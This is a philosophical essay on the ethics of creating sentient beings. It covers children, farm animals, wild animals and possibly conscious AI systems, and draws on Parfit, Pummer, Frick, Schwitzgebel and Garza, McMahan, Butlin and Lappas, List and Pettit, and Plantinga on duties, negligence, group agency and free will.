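The same pattern appears outside the ethics of creation, in cases where one may do nothing but may not do the lesser of two good acts. Parfit (1979), in *Correspondence*, imagines that he could save either the life of his opponent, Charles Fried, or Fried's umbrella, and that either act would require a heroic sacrifice. Others could criticise him for saving the umbrella, but not for doing neither.

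Horton developed this pattern into the all-or-nothing problem, which *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) sets out. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. You may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. It is wrong to save only one, because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. It seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than save only one. But if you dislike one of the children and will save only the other, surely you shouldn't be discouraged from doing that.

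Horton proposes that your obligation depends on what you are willing to give up. If you aren't willing to lose your arms for either child, you may do nothing. If you are willing to lose them for one, losing them doesn't justify leaving the other, so you ought to save both. If you still aren't going to save both, you ought to save one. Pummer points out that on this view nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond their duty, since they must have been willing to make it. The view also implies that selfish people are obligated to do less than generous people.

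Pummer instead denies that you ought to save neither if you aren't going to save both. In another of his cases, one button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and another child's foot. Pressing either will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. It is wrong to press the first button, because you could save the foot too without suffering any more, but it would be absurd to require you to let a hundred children die because you aren't going to save the foot. So he thinks you have a conditional permission to do the next best thing if you aren't going to do the best.

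By the same reasoning, a couple who aren't going to care for a daughter might still be permitted to have one. This is much harder to accept. "If you aren't going to look after a child, don't have one" sounds like good advice, but "If you aren't going to save both children, let them both die" sounds monstrous. This is probably because children die if nobody rescues them, whereas nobody suffers if the couple stay childless.

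The couple's choice is closer to another of Pummer's examples, in which you may say something nice or nothing, but not something nasty, so if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing. The comparison is still inexact because a nasty remark leaves someone worse off than silence would. Anyone who thinks the neglected girl benefits from being alive therefore has some reason to treat the couple like the rescuer who saves only one child.

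The couple also differ from that rescuer in how much they would have to sacrifice to do better. The rescuer could save the second child with no extra sacrifice, but caring for a daughter takes far more time, money and sleep than neglecting her. So to explain why neglect is wrong, we have to say that parents must make this sacrifice because she is their daughter, even though a stranger could reasonably decline to.

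In *Making people happy, not making happy people*, Johann Frick (2014) argues that having a child is similar in structure to making a promise. You don't have to promise to help a friend move house, but if you promise, you have to help. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) holds that our reasons to give people well-being depend on their existing. On this view, the farm couple have no reason to have a daughter just because she would be happy, but if they have her, they have a strong reason to make her happy.

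Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, describe Frick's central principle as wide-scope, which means that the "if" is part of what one has reason to do. In the same way, you can satisfy a duty to care for a child if you have one either by caring for a child or by not having one. This matches the verdicts most people would give about the table. It also explains why the couple's options narrow once the girl is born. They can no longer comply by not having a child, and abandoning her wouldn't change that.

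*Good lives and un/conditional value*, a 2015 blog post, objects that this is a bleak view, on which good lives have no real value and there is only the risk that lives will go badly. This is a fair objection to the claim that a child's future happiness is no reason to have the child. But people can reject that claim and still accept the duty to care for any child they have. They can believe that happy lives are worth creating and that this doesn't entitle anyone to neglect the person who lives one.

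### People who could care but wouldn't

Suppose the farm couple know that they could get up at night for a sick child but wouldn't. It is unclear whether being able to look after a daughter makes it permissible for them to have one.

A similar question arises in a case made famous by Jackson and Pargetter (1986) in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review, whereas if he declines, someone else will write a reasonable one. Actualists say he ought to decline, because of what he *would* do if he accepted. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because he *could* accept and write the review, which is the best course open to him. The two sides can agree about what he is able to do but disagree about which of those things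 are morally relevant options (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019).

A possibilist can say that the farm couple are permitted to have a daughter, because they could both have her and care for her, and doing both would be permissible. On this view, they would do wrong only later, by neglecting her.

An actualist who simply adds up the welfare in the table would tell the couple to have a daughter even though they would neglect her, because the result is a life at 10 instead of no life at all. Procrastinate's case is different, because accepting leads to a worse result than declining. To conclude that the couple shouldn't have her, an actualist has to rank having and neglecting a daughter below having no child, and the best reason to do so is that neglect breaks a duty to her. So actualists need something like Frick's conditional duty before they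 can condemn the couple for having a child.

Both views have problems. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, Procrastinate is asked to comment on a graduate student's paper before a job talk. Suppose that if he agrees and then fails to do it, the student gets no job and commits suicide. Possibilism still implies that he ought to agree, because he could write the comments. It could likewise allow a man to have a child he knows he would beat, because he could control himself. A friend who knew him would advise against it. Possibilists answer that good advice can differ from what someone ought to do. Fred Feldman gives the example of a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. This may explain the friend's advice, but it is less helpful to the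 man himself, who isn't trying to trick anybody and only wants to know whether to have a child.

Possibilism can also excuse him from working on his character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but who will give the money only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer's arguments for helping the poor. Because he could give it anyway, possibilism doesn't require him to read. Similarly, it might not require a man with a violent temper to get help before he becomes a father, because he could be patient without it.

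The usual complaint about actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by being bad, as Procrastinate avoids a chore by being lazy. This hardly matters for the farm couple, since they had no obligation to have a child. A more serious problem is that actualism can require bad behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism requires him to kill the one, even though he could kill nobody. Likewise, a dog breeder who will raise ten neglected litters in the autumn unless he raises one this spring would have an obligation to breed puppies now, even though he could stop breeding dogs.

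Jackson and Pargetter reply that what someone ought to do depends on which options we are considering. The breeder ought to breed the litter if we consider only what he can do this spring, but ought not to if we consider everything he can do this year. This avoids a contradiction, but the breeder may reasonably want to know which answer to act on.

Possibilists can come close to the actualist answer by adding a conditional obligation. The farm couple ought to care for any child they have, and given that they wouldn't, they ought not to have one. This seems the best answer, because it counts their future neglect as a reason not to have a child without excusing the neglect if they do. In practice, couples can't be certain how they will behave. Most could fail under enough strain, and it would be unreasonable to forbid them all to have children. But the more likely a couple are to neglect a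 child, the more reason they have to change something first or not have one.

### A debt for being alive

If we compare a being's treatment with never having existed, its maker can also seem to have rights over it. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine that you build a robot with human-like intelligence and feelings for $1,000 and pay $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, you decide to switch it off and spend the $10 a month on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, you reply that it owes you its life and should be grateful for the time it has had.

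Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this with a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son has a happy life until he turns nine. The couple then decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying to raise him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. The couple argue that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, and that he had eight good years. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this odious, and they think killing the robot would be much the same.

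On their son's ninth birthday, Ana and Vijay can no longer choose not to have had him, so their comparison of his short life with no life at all no longer applies. They can only raise him or kill him, and killing him deprives him of the rest of his life. He has the same kind of complaint as the neglected girl, but he has lost more.

The parents can still say that their son's eight years of life were inseparable from his early death, since they would not have had him on any other terms. But this, like OpenMind's "realistic alternative", only describes what they were willing to do. They could give him a tenth year by not buying the boat. Their defence would be no stronger if they had planned his death from the start, because they would then have conceived him intending to kill him, which seems worse than changing their minds.

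The idea of a debt doesn't help the parents either. Their son never borrowed anything, and Schwitzgebel and Garza observe that even if he owes them his existence in some sense, they can't collect the debt by ending his life. If causing someone to exist gave people a claim on his life, his grandparents would have one too, and perhaps so would the bus driver who took his parents to their hotel. A person also has plans for his own future and a right to object when someone else decides to end it, however generous his creators were.

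### The happy steer and the logic of the larder

Schwitzgebel and Garza are less sure about a steer that grazes happily until the rancher kills it for meat. The rancher would not have bred it except to kill it for meat, and its life was good overall, so one might think that breeding and killing it, taken together, were acceptable.

Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, attacked the claim that eating pork is a kindness to pigs because without bacon there would be very few of them. In his 1914 essay "Logic of the Larder", he called it nonsense to compare an animal's life with non-existence, because only a being that already exists can be better or worse off. He added that slave-breeders had made the same excuse, and that it would justify parents in treating their children almost any way they liked.

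His second point is more convincing than his first. Many people can understand the idea that a life of unrelieved agony is worse than none, so comparing existence with nonexistence may make sense. But even if the steer benefits from existing, it doesn't follow that the rancher may kill it, any more than it follows that Ana and Vijay may kill their son.

Jeff McMahan's "Eating Animals the Nice Way" (2008) considers the most favourable version of raising animals for food, in which they live contentedly and die without pain or fear. McMahan argues that ranchers can't count breeding a steer as a favour that offsets killing it, because no steer would have been worse off if they hadn't bred it. Once the steer exists, it has an interest in continuing to live. Killing it gives people only the extra pleasure of eating beef rather than something else. McMahan thinks the steer's interest outweighs that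 pleasure, even if the interest is weaker than a person's interest in survival.

The argument still seems less outrageous when applied to the steer than to the boy. To see whether this is because the rancher bred the steer, suppose a second steer, just as contented, wanders in from the wild. If the rancher may kill this one for meat, it must be because a steer loses fairly little by dying, and that reason would apply to any steer. If he may not, it is hard to see how having bred the first steer could give him permission to kill it, since causing a being to exist normally adds to what one owes it. In either case, the package deal does not help justify the killing. The contrast between the steer and the boy shows at most that killing animals is less serious than killing people.

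A defender of the rancher can reply that we should judge the practice as a whole. If ranchers had to keep every steer into old age, they would breed hardly any. Society's choice is therefore between happy steers that die young and almost no steers, and anyone who thinks happy lives are worth creating has a reason to prefer the first. This argument is better because society can still choose to have no steers when it decides whether to allow the practice. But we would reject a law that let parents kill their nine-year-olds even if it led to many more happy children, so the defender must again rely on the claim that a steer loses less by dying than a child does.

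That claim may well be true. McMahan's doubts about how closely a baby is connected to its future also apply to a steer, since a steer probably has few plans. This may make killing it less wrong, but it doesn't follow that a slightly better meal is a good enough reason to kill it. The argument also applies only to animals whose lives are good, so it doesn't justify farms where the animals are miserable.

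McMahan also considered animals whose genes would make them die at the age when their meat is best. Nobody would have to kill them, and no animal of that kind could have lived longer. Life and early death would be inseparable for them, like Amy's life and her arm. An ordinary rancher can't say the same of his steer, which would live for years if he left it alone.

### Creators who change

The creators discussed so far have behaved roughly as anyone would have predicted. But suppose Dan has a child after a drunken night with someone he barely knows. He has no money and has given no thought to being a father, yet within a year he is devoted to the boy. Nora saves for years, reads widely about parenting and has every reason to expect to be a good mother. After she loses her job, she starts drinking and then hitting her son. These outcomes may seem to show that Dan was right to have a child and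 Nora was wrong.

Bernard Williams argued in "Moral Luck" (1976) that some choices can be justified only by how they turn out. His example was a version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in the South Seas. He can't know beforehand whether he has the talent. If an injury on the journey stops him from painting, he may never find out whether he was right to go. If he gets there and paints badly, he will have to admit that his choice was unjustified. Williams added that even if Gauguin succeeds, he may still be unable to justify himself to the people he hurt.

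In his reply to Williams, Thomas Nagel gave the more everyday example of a father who leaves the bath running with the baby in it and suddenly remembers. As he runs upstairs, he knows that if the baby has drowned, he has done something awful, and if it hasn't, he has only been careless. His carelessness is the same either way. Nagel thought that we are committed to judging people only for what they control, yet we constantly judge them for results they don't control.

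Dan is like the father who finds the baby safe. We may be less angry with him because things went well, but his luck doesn't excuse the risk he took, just as the slaveholder's death didn't excuse the yacht couple. If Dan's brother planned to do the same because it had worked out for Dan, we would tell the brother not to.

But Dan's devotion isn't much like Gauguin's talent, because he doesn't simply discover it. He has to get up at night, find work and stop going out. We can give him credit for this without treating it as part of his decision to have sex. Luck also played some part, since another man might have fallen ill or been out of work that year.

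Whether Nora's decision to have a child was wrong depends on whether we judge it by the facts or by what she could have known. An actualist who goes by the facts could say it was wrong all along, because she was going to hit the child. Her later violence would then reveal that the decision was wrong, rather than make it wrong. But nobody could have told her this at the time, so it would be unfair to blame her for the decision. If we judge it by the evidence she had, it was permissible. On either view, she is to blame for hitting her son, and he can complain about that without showing that she should never have had him.

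People who say that later treatment decides whether a creation was right may also be judging more than the decision to create. "Having a child" can mean conceiving one, or it can mean both conceiving and raising one. In the wider sense, what Dan does when his son is ten is part of what we are judging. Dan started badly but went on to care for his son, while Nora had a son and mistreated him. Later conduct affects our judgment of the whole course of having and raising a child because it is part of that course, but it doesn't follow that it changes what was reasonable on the first day.

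### Making up for it

A wrong that can't be undone can sometimes be repaired, but it was still wrong. If I break your window and pay for it, you have no further claim on me for the glass, but I still shouldn't have broken it. A creator who tries to make amends may even be admitting that they did something wrong.

Ordinary good care doesn't obviously make up for earlier neglect. Suppose a father ignores his daughter until she is six and then becomes an excellent parent. She was already entitled to good care from the age of six onwards, so he is only starting to do what he should have done all along. Similarly, a tenant who starts paying rent each month still owes the rent he missed last year. To make up for the first six years, the father would have to do something extra, such as finding treatment for any harm his neglect caused and spending more time with her than a father normally would.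 He would also have to tell her honestly what he did. Even then, some of the loss may be permanent, because she can't have her early childhood again.

Dan has less to repair. If the careless beginning did not harm his son, Dan owes him no compensation. At most, he owes his son an apology for taking so little interest in what his life would be like.

Apologising for having created someone is difficult. People who apologise usually wish they hadn't done what they are apologising for, and Dan is very glad that he has his son. The boy might also be hurt to hear that his father regretted having him. Janna Thompson discussed a similar difficulty in "The Apology Paradox" (2000). Many people alive today would never have been born without some historical injustice, so it seems insincere for them to apologise for it while being glad to exist. She suggested that they can regret that their existence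 depended on the injustice without regretting that they exist. Dan can likewise be sorry that he was so careless about something that mattered so much, without wishing for a different outcome.

Some creators feel they must make amends even though they did nothing wrong. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something that a bystander wouldn't, and we would think less of him if he got over it too quickly. A careful parent whose child turns out to have a painful illness may feel much the same. She may stay up researching treatments partly because she feels responsible, even though she would be wrong to conclude that she shouldn't have had the child.

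The created being can also forgive its creator, or refuse to. Dan's son may forgive him readily, and Nora's may never forgive her, however hard she tries to make it up to him. Neither response settles whether the parent was right to have a child, because people often forgive real wrongs and some never forgive a parent who did nothing wrong.

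## Can a creation be judged if its creator did not intend it or could not choose?

Unlike Nora's son, who can decide whether to forgive her, a tadpole that starves a few days after hatching has nobody to forgive, because nobody decided that it should exist. There may still be something to judge, since someone who says "That should never have happened" may mean that the outcome is bad, that somebody acted wrongly, that somebody is to blame, or that somebody must now help.

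An outcome can be bad even if no agent caused it, as with Charlie's leukaemia. But only an agent, someone who can consider reasons and act on them, can act wrongly. An agent is to blame only if they also knew, or should have known, what they were doing and, on most views, acted freely. Only an agent can have a duty to help, but it need not be the agent who caused the problem. If you find a baby on your doorstep, you have a duty to help, even if someone else left it there.

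### Animals that nobody decided to create

Unless a God planned it, evolution has produced sentient animals in vast numbers without anyone intending them. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, argues that most of them have bad lives. People who picture wild animals tend to think of adult elephants or tigers, but most animals are small and die young. Biologists call a species K-selected if its members have few offspring and look after them, and r-selected if they have a great many and give them little or no care. The letters come from a standard equation for how fast a population grows:

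dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they reproduce, and K is the largest number their environment can support. Growth stops when N reaches K, however high r is. In a stable population, each pair therefore leaves about two offspring that survive to replace them. But a bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs, so nearly all of its young must die early.

Many offspring die before they can feel anything. Horta thinks that many others live just long enough to become sentient before starving or being eaten by a predator. They have hardly any time for pleasure, and their deaths are probably painful, so he concludes that their lives contain more bad than good. The suffering has no evolutionary use. Horta calls it a by-product of a way of reproducing that succeeds in passing on genes.

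If a person bred thousands of frogs and let nearly all of them starve, most of us would call the outcome bad and the breeder cruel. If the frogs starved in the wild instead, there would be nobody to call cruel, but they would suffer just as much. John Stuart Mill wrote in "Nature" that nature does every day nearly everything that people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another. Philosophers who write about wild animal suffering call it bad because of what it is like for the animals.

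Horta's claim that suffering outweighs happiness in nature is much less certain. He concedes that many small animals may not be sentient, and that a very short life can't contain much suffering, but he thinks there are enough animals to outweigh both points. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive wild animal welfare*, argue that until scientists have better ways to measure wild animals' welfare, both sides are relying only on intuitions, which can support either view. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whose work Horta draws on, later helped correct an error in his own model, and the corrected version leaves the question open. But we can still say that starvation is bad for an animal without knowing whether suffering outweighs happiness overall.

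Horta concludes that we should try to intervene in nature to reduce this harm. He thinks that only a speciesist, someone who gives animals' interests less weight because of their species, could disagree. That doesn't seem to follow, because one can care about the tadpoles and not know how to help them. If we fed them, more would survive to breed, and the population would grow until it reached a new limit, where thousands more would starve. In *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), Clare Palmer gives a different reason for disagreeing. She argues that we generally owe help to animals that people have made dependent or vulnerable, such as pets and livestock, but not to wild ones. Her view resembles the causal account of what parents owe.

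Palmer's view explains why a farmer must feed his own sheep but needn't feed wild deer. It is less convincing when help is easy. A walker who leaves a fawn to drown in a bog when he could free it in a minute seems to do something wrong, even though no human put it there. The badness of wild suffering therefore gives bystanders some reason to help, but how much they must do depends on what would work and how much they would have to sacrifice.

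### What should a creator have known?

People can also create sentient beings without meaning to. Suppose Tom has two dogs that both carry a painful hereditary hip disease. He knows the female is in season but leaves the gate between them open because he can't be bothered to get up. He is reckless, because he is aware of a serious risk and takes it without a good reason. If the risk never occurs to him, though it would occur to any sensible dog owner, he is negligent. If he locks the gate and a storm blows it down, he is neither. In all three cases he has puppies to look after, even though he didn't intend to breed them.

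Blame for negligence is harder to explain than blame for recklessness, because a negligent person doesn't knowingly take a risk. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance itself. That requires an earlier moment when they knowingly did something wrong, and often there was none. George Sher replies in *Who Knew?* (2009) with the case of a woman who forgets her dog in a hot car while she sorts out a problem at her children's school. She never decided to risk the dog's life, yet we blame her. She shouldn't have left the dog there, whether or not she is to blame for it.

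Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have done. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Locking a gate takes little effort, so Tom was clearly negligent by this test. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), on crimes involving AI agents, gives a version that weighs the foreseeable risk against the expected benefit, and notes that scholars dispute it. It warns that developers may claim benefits so large that even serious risks look small beside them. They may also say they can't predict the harms, even while claiming to predict the benefits.

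The formula is harder to apply to creation because of the non-identity problem. If the puppies' lives are worth living, the loss seems to be zero, so the formula wouldn't require Tom to take any care in creating them. Someone who agrees with Shiffrin would still count the pain in their hips as a harm. Most courts have refused to compensate children who sue over their own birth, partly because judges can't compare a life with no life. The formula is easier to apply once the puppies exist, for example if Tom doesn't notice that they are limping.

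What a creator should have known also depends on the creator's expertise. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes holding AI developers to the standard of a prudent expert, who understands how the models can fail and acts on what they reveal. The proposal concerns legal responsibility for AI systems, but the same standard could apply to a maker whose own tests show signs of sentience. A maker who avoids such tests so as not to find out would have no excuse either.

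*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends treating AI systems as non-conscious unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary, partly because of the risks to people of doing otherwise. On this view, researchers shouldn't worry about harming AI systems merely because they might be conscious. But we can guard against a possibility without believing it is real, as drivers do when they slow down near a school in case a child runs into the road.

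The opposite policy, which *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) calls the Avoidance Strategy, is not to make an AI system if we are unsure whether it would be conscious. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide which systems are conscious. But it could prohibit many systems that feel nothing, since people can rarely be sure that a system isn't conscious.

### Would people make digital minds on purpose?

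Experts disagree about how often artificial minds would come about by accident. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a February and March 2025 survey of 67 experts on digital minds, defined as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. One question asked them to estimate what proportion of the digital minds existing ten years after the first one would have been created by humans who intended to create digital minds.

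Caviola and Saad's questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created in or before 2040, even if they thought this unlikely, and to ignore systems with a much lower capacity for welfare than a typical human.

The 52 people who answered fell into three clusters. One large group expected humans to create few or none of these minds on purpose, another expected them to create most or all on purpose, and a smaller group gave answers near 50%. The median answer was 37% and the mean 43.6%, but answers varied widely, with a gap of 85 percentage points between the upper and lower quartiles.

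Those who expected deliberate creation argued that once people understand how digital consciousness works, they will be able to control whether they create it, and that some customers would want conscious systems, for example as companions. Participants on the other side suggested that consciousness might be a side effect of building systems for other purposes, perhaps including conversation. Developers might wrongly assume that they would notice if a system were conscious. They might also have little reason to aim for consciousness if conscious and unconscious systems behaved alike, or might avoid it because the ethics made them uncomfortable.

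The question is somewhat open to interpretation. If a company creates one digital mind by accident, discovers this and then makes a million copies, nearly all of the resulting minds will have been created deliberately. It is also unclear how to count minds that other AI systems create on purpose, a possibility several participants raised in answer to another question.

The sample was also skewed. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI organisations, and they warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are probably overrepresented. Participants rated from 1 to 7 their connection to the communities around LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum, websites where people often discuss such topics, and more than half of the 52 who answered chose 7. The survey's list of reasons is therefore more useful than its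 percentages.

### If a maker creates a mind by accident

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, propose five principles on an organisation's research objectives, when it may develop conscious systems, how gradually it should proceed, what it should share and how it should talk about its work. They recommend these principles even to organisations that do advanced AI research but have no interest in consciousness, because such organisations might create a conscious system by accident.

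Butlin and Lappas cited Perceiver, a neural network design from 2021, as evidence that developers could create a conscious system without meaning to. Its designers unintentionally reproduced some elements of a global workspace, a system that makes information available to many mental processes at once and that one leading theory identifies as the basis of consciousness. The example shows that engineers can build a feature that matters to a theory of consciousness without having the theory in mind. This is not evidence that Perceiver was conscious, and Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to believe that any existing system was.

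Butlin and Lappas ask organisations to assess their systems for consciousness before and during training and before and after release, and to have independent experts audit the process. They also recommend that organisations add capabilities gradually and understand their existing systems before building new ones. If an organisation comes to believe it has accidentally created a conscious system, they say it should generally pause the work and not deploy the system.

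If these principles became standard practice, a company that ignored them would find it hard to claim it couldn't have known. But pausing doesn't settle what to do with a system that already exists. Switching it off might be comparable to killing an animal, and leaving it running might prolong its distress. Butlin and Lappas ask what destroying such a system would mean, but they leave it to other work to set out principles for systems we can confidently expect to be conscious.

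Butlin and Lappas also acknowledge that a company may have a strong commercial incentive to ignore signs of consciousness if attending to them would interfere with a release. (Conscium, a company to which Lappas belongs, funded Butlin's part in their work.) They think laws will probably be necessary. However, a badly designed law could make matters worse. The online essay *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* favours at least a temporary ban, but notes that someone who suspects they have broken it may hide the evidence and then be unwilling to help the being.

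### Can a company intend to create someone?

The median estimate in Caviola and Saad's survey was that companies would produce 65% of digital minds. A company has no brain, so it isn't obvious that it can intend anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups can, partly because a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

Suppose a company's rule is to hold back any system that shows signs of consciousness and that might find its work distressing. Three directors consider a new system:

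| Director | Does it show signs of consciousness? | Might the work distress it? | Should we hold it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director applies the rule correctly, but the majority's answers are inconsistent. If the directors vote only on whether to hold the system back, they will release it, although a majority accepts each reason for holding it back. To be consistent, the company must sometimes reach a conclusion that most of its directors reject. List and Pettit think a group organised to form consistent judgements and act on them is an agent, even though everything it does depends on its members.

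Manuel Velasquez has objected that only human beings perform a company's acts, so only they can have the intentions behind them. This is a reasonable worry about what intentions are, but saying that a company plans to build something is often more informative than listing what each employee wants, especially if the plan continues after everyone who drew it up has left.

The harder case is a sentient being that nobody in the company intended to create. One team might give a system a lasting memory, another might teach it to monitor its own states, and a third might train it with rewards and penalties. Each team might be reasonably careful without anyone seeing all the evidence of sentience. The company could still be negligent, because it could have given somebody the job of putting the evidence together. Some individuals could also be to blame, such as a manager who discouraged questions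 or an engineer who noticed the signs and kept quiet.

The law has sometimes struggled to hold groups responsible for harm. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but a later prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed because English law then required prosecutors to find a sufficiently senior person who was also guilty. List and Pettit use the case to argue that unless we hold the group responsible, people can organise themselves so that nobody answers for serious harm.

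It is easier to say who should help. The company controls the system and normally has the money and knowledge to look after it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes one who says that developers have a strong obligation to ensure responsible treatment of AI systems and stresses the developers' causal influence. But if the company goes bankrupt, the being will still need someone to look after it, as the baby on the doorstep does. And if the creators were a thousand volunteers who shared code without a common plan, there may be no group agent to hold responsible, and we could blame individual volunteers only for what they themselves did or overlooked.

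### If the creator could not have done otherwise

Some creators have no choice in the ordinary sense. Slaveholders in America forced some enslaved women to bear children. The slaveholders were wrong to do this, and the women did nothing wrong by having the children. A child's enslavement was just as bad as it would have been if the mother had chosen to conceive.

Philosophers have also described divine creators who don't choose. In the third century, Plotinus held that everything else comes from a first principle, the One, without any decision to create, somewhat as light comes from the sun. William Rowe argued in *Can God Be Free?* (2004) that if a perfectly good God has to create the best possible world, it makes little sense to thank or praise God for it. On his argument, a lack of freedom would remove credit as well as blame, though the world would be no less good for the people in it.

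If determinism is true, every creator may be in a similar position. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, which would include the yacht couple's decision to sign their contract. Compatibilists think the couple could still be free in the sense that matters for blame, since they understood what they were doing, wanted to do it and could respond to reasons. Derk Pereboom disagrees, arguing in *Living without Free Will* (2001) that we lack the control we would need to deserve blame, and that chance in our decisions wouldn't supply it. He means deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good.

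Pereboom thinks an act can be wrong even if nobody deserves blame for it, so he doesn't infer that the couple did nothing wrong. Being sold is still terrible for the boy. We could restrain the couple to protect other children, much as we quarantine people with a dangerous disease who have done nothing to deserve it. We could also protest at what they did and try to get them to change.

The main objection is that wrongness also seems to require freedom, because it makes no sense to say that people ought to do what they can't do. Ishtiyaque Haji has developed arguments of this kind. Applied to the couple, the reasoning is:

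1. If it was wrong to conceive the boy, the couple ought not to have conceived him.
2. If they ought not to have conceived him, they could have refrained.
3. If determinism is true, they could not have refrained.

So if determinism is true, conceiving him wasn't wrong. The argument also casts doubt on the judgement that someone must now help. If a neighbour could free the boy but is causally determined not to, the same reasoning implies that the neighbour has no duty to free him. Only the judgement that his slavery is bad would clearly survive.

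A compatibilist can reject the third premise. We say that Professor Procrastinate could write his review even though he won't, because he has the time and the ability and nobody is stopping him. In that sense, the couple could have refrained too. Others reject the second premise. They say that a man who gambles away the money he owes still ought to repay it, although he no longer can. One might answer that his obligation was to keep the money, which seemed possible at the time.

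Pereboom offers another reply in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). He distinguishes an "ought" that demands a particular action, which may require that the person can do it, from an "ought" that only recommends what would be best. The second kind can apply even to people who couldn't have acted differently, and hearing it may change what they do next. But a recommendation seems too weak for the yacht couple. Most of us think we can demand, not merely recommend, that people not breed children for sale.

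A judgment about creating a child would be more useful to a couple who are still deciding whether to have one. Even if their choice is determined, they don't know what it will be, and they can't find out by waiting, because what happens depends partly on what they decide. They still have to compare having the child with not having it, and determinism gives them no reason to prefer either.

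## Does it matter whether the created being has free will?

Free will here means the control over our actions that we need to deserve praise or blame for them. A being without it can still be badly harmed. If determinism takes away the yacht couple's free will, it also takes away their son's, but it would be strange to conclude that his slavery therefore matters less, since the work is just as hard and he wants to leave just as much.

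### Beings that can't choose

A newborn baby can't weigh reasons, so it would be unreasonable to blame it for crying at night. But a nurse who notices an open pin in its nappy and leaves it there harms the baby, and most people would say she wrongs it too. The pin is bad for the baby because it hurts, and the baby's inability to plan a way to avoid it doesn't lessen the pain. The same is true of a lamb with a broken leg. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals is "Can they suffer?" rather than whether they can reason or talk.

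Some philosophers accept that we can harm a lamb but deny that we can wrong it. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, quotes Kant's claim that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work violates no duty to the dog. Kant thought the man damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. On this account, a castaway who tortures his dog and will never meet another human being does nothing worse than coarsen himself, which leaves out the dog's suffering.

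Views that base moral status on rational choice have difficulty accounting for babies. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, note that most philosophers who hold such views want to include infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, and so also count beings that have the right kind of potential or belong to the right kind of group. This gives babies moral status, but it hardly explains why a nurse should remove a pin that is pricking a baby. If the baby had an illness that was certain to kill it within a week, it would never choose anything, and the nurse would have just as much reason to remove the pin.

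A creator can owe something to a being that will never make a free choice, but free will changes what the creator owes. A father may carry his screaming two-year-old out of a shop, but not his grown daughter, who has a claim to decide where she goes. She can also release him from an obligation, as Satta's shipwrecked stranger can by declining help. And she can deserve blame for how her life turns out. If she gambles away a good start, her father may be able to say that he did his part, which a farmer can never say about a starving lamb. Many religious believers have defended God in a similar way.

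### Free creatures who do evil

One way to excuse God for the evil people do is to say that he gave them free will and they misused it. In "Evil and Omnipotence" (1955), J. L. Mackie asked why God didn't make people who always freely choose well. People sometimes choose well, and it seems possible for a person to do so every time. Mackie argued that an omnipotent and perfectly good God would have made only people like that.

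Alvin Plantinga gave the best-known answer in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974). He called it a defence because he wanted only to show that God and evil could both exist, which Mackie had denied. He didn't claim to know why God allows evil. According to Plantinga, a world with free creatures who do more good than evil is more valuable than a world without free creatures. A creator may therefore be justified in making free beings even though they may do and suffer evil. God can't cause them always to do right, because then they wouldn't be doing it freely.

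Mackie's God might not need to cause anything, because he could foresee how each possible person would freely behave and create only the ones who would behave well. Plantinga replies that God doesn't control what people would freely do. In his example, a mayor of Boston accepts a bribe of $35,000. Suppose he would also have accepted $20,000. God could then arrange for him to receive the smaller offer, and could force him to refuse it, but couldn't bring about a situation in which he freely refuses it. Plantinga thinks it is possible that everyone God could have made would do wrong at least once if left free. In that case God couldn't have created a world with free people and no evil.

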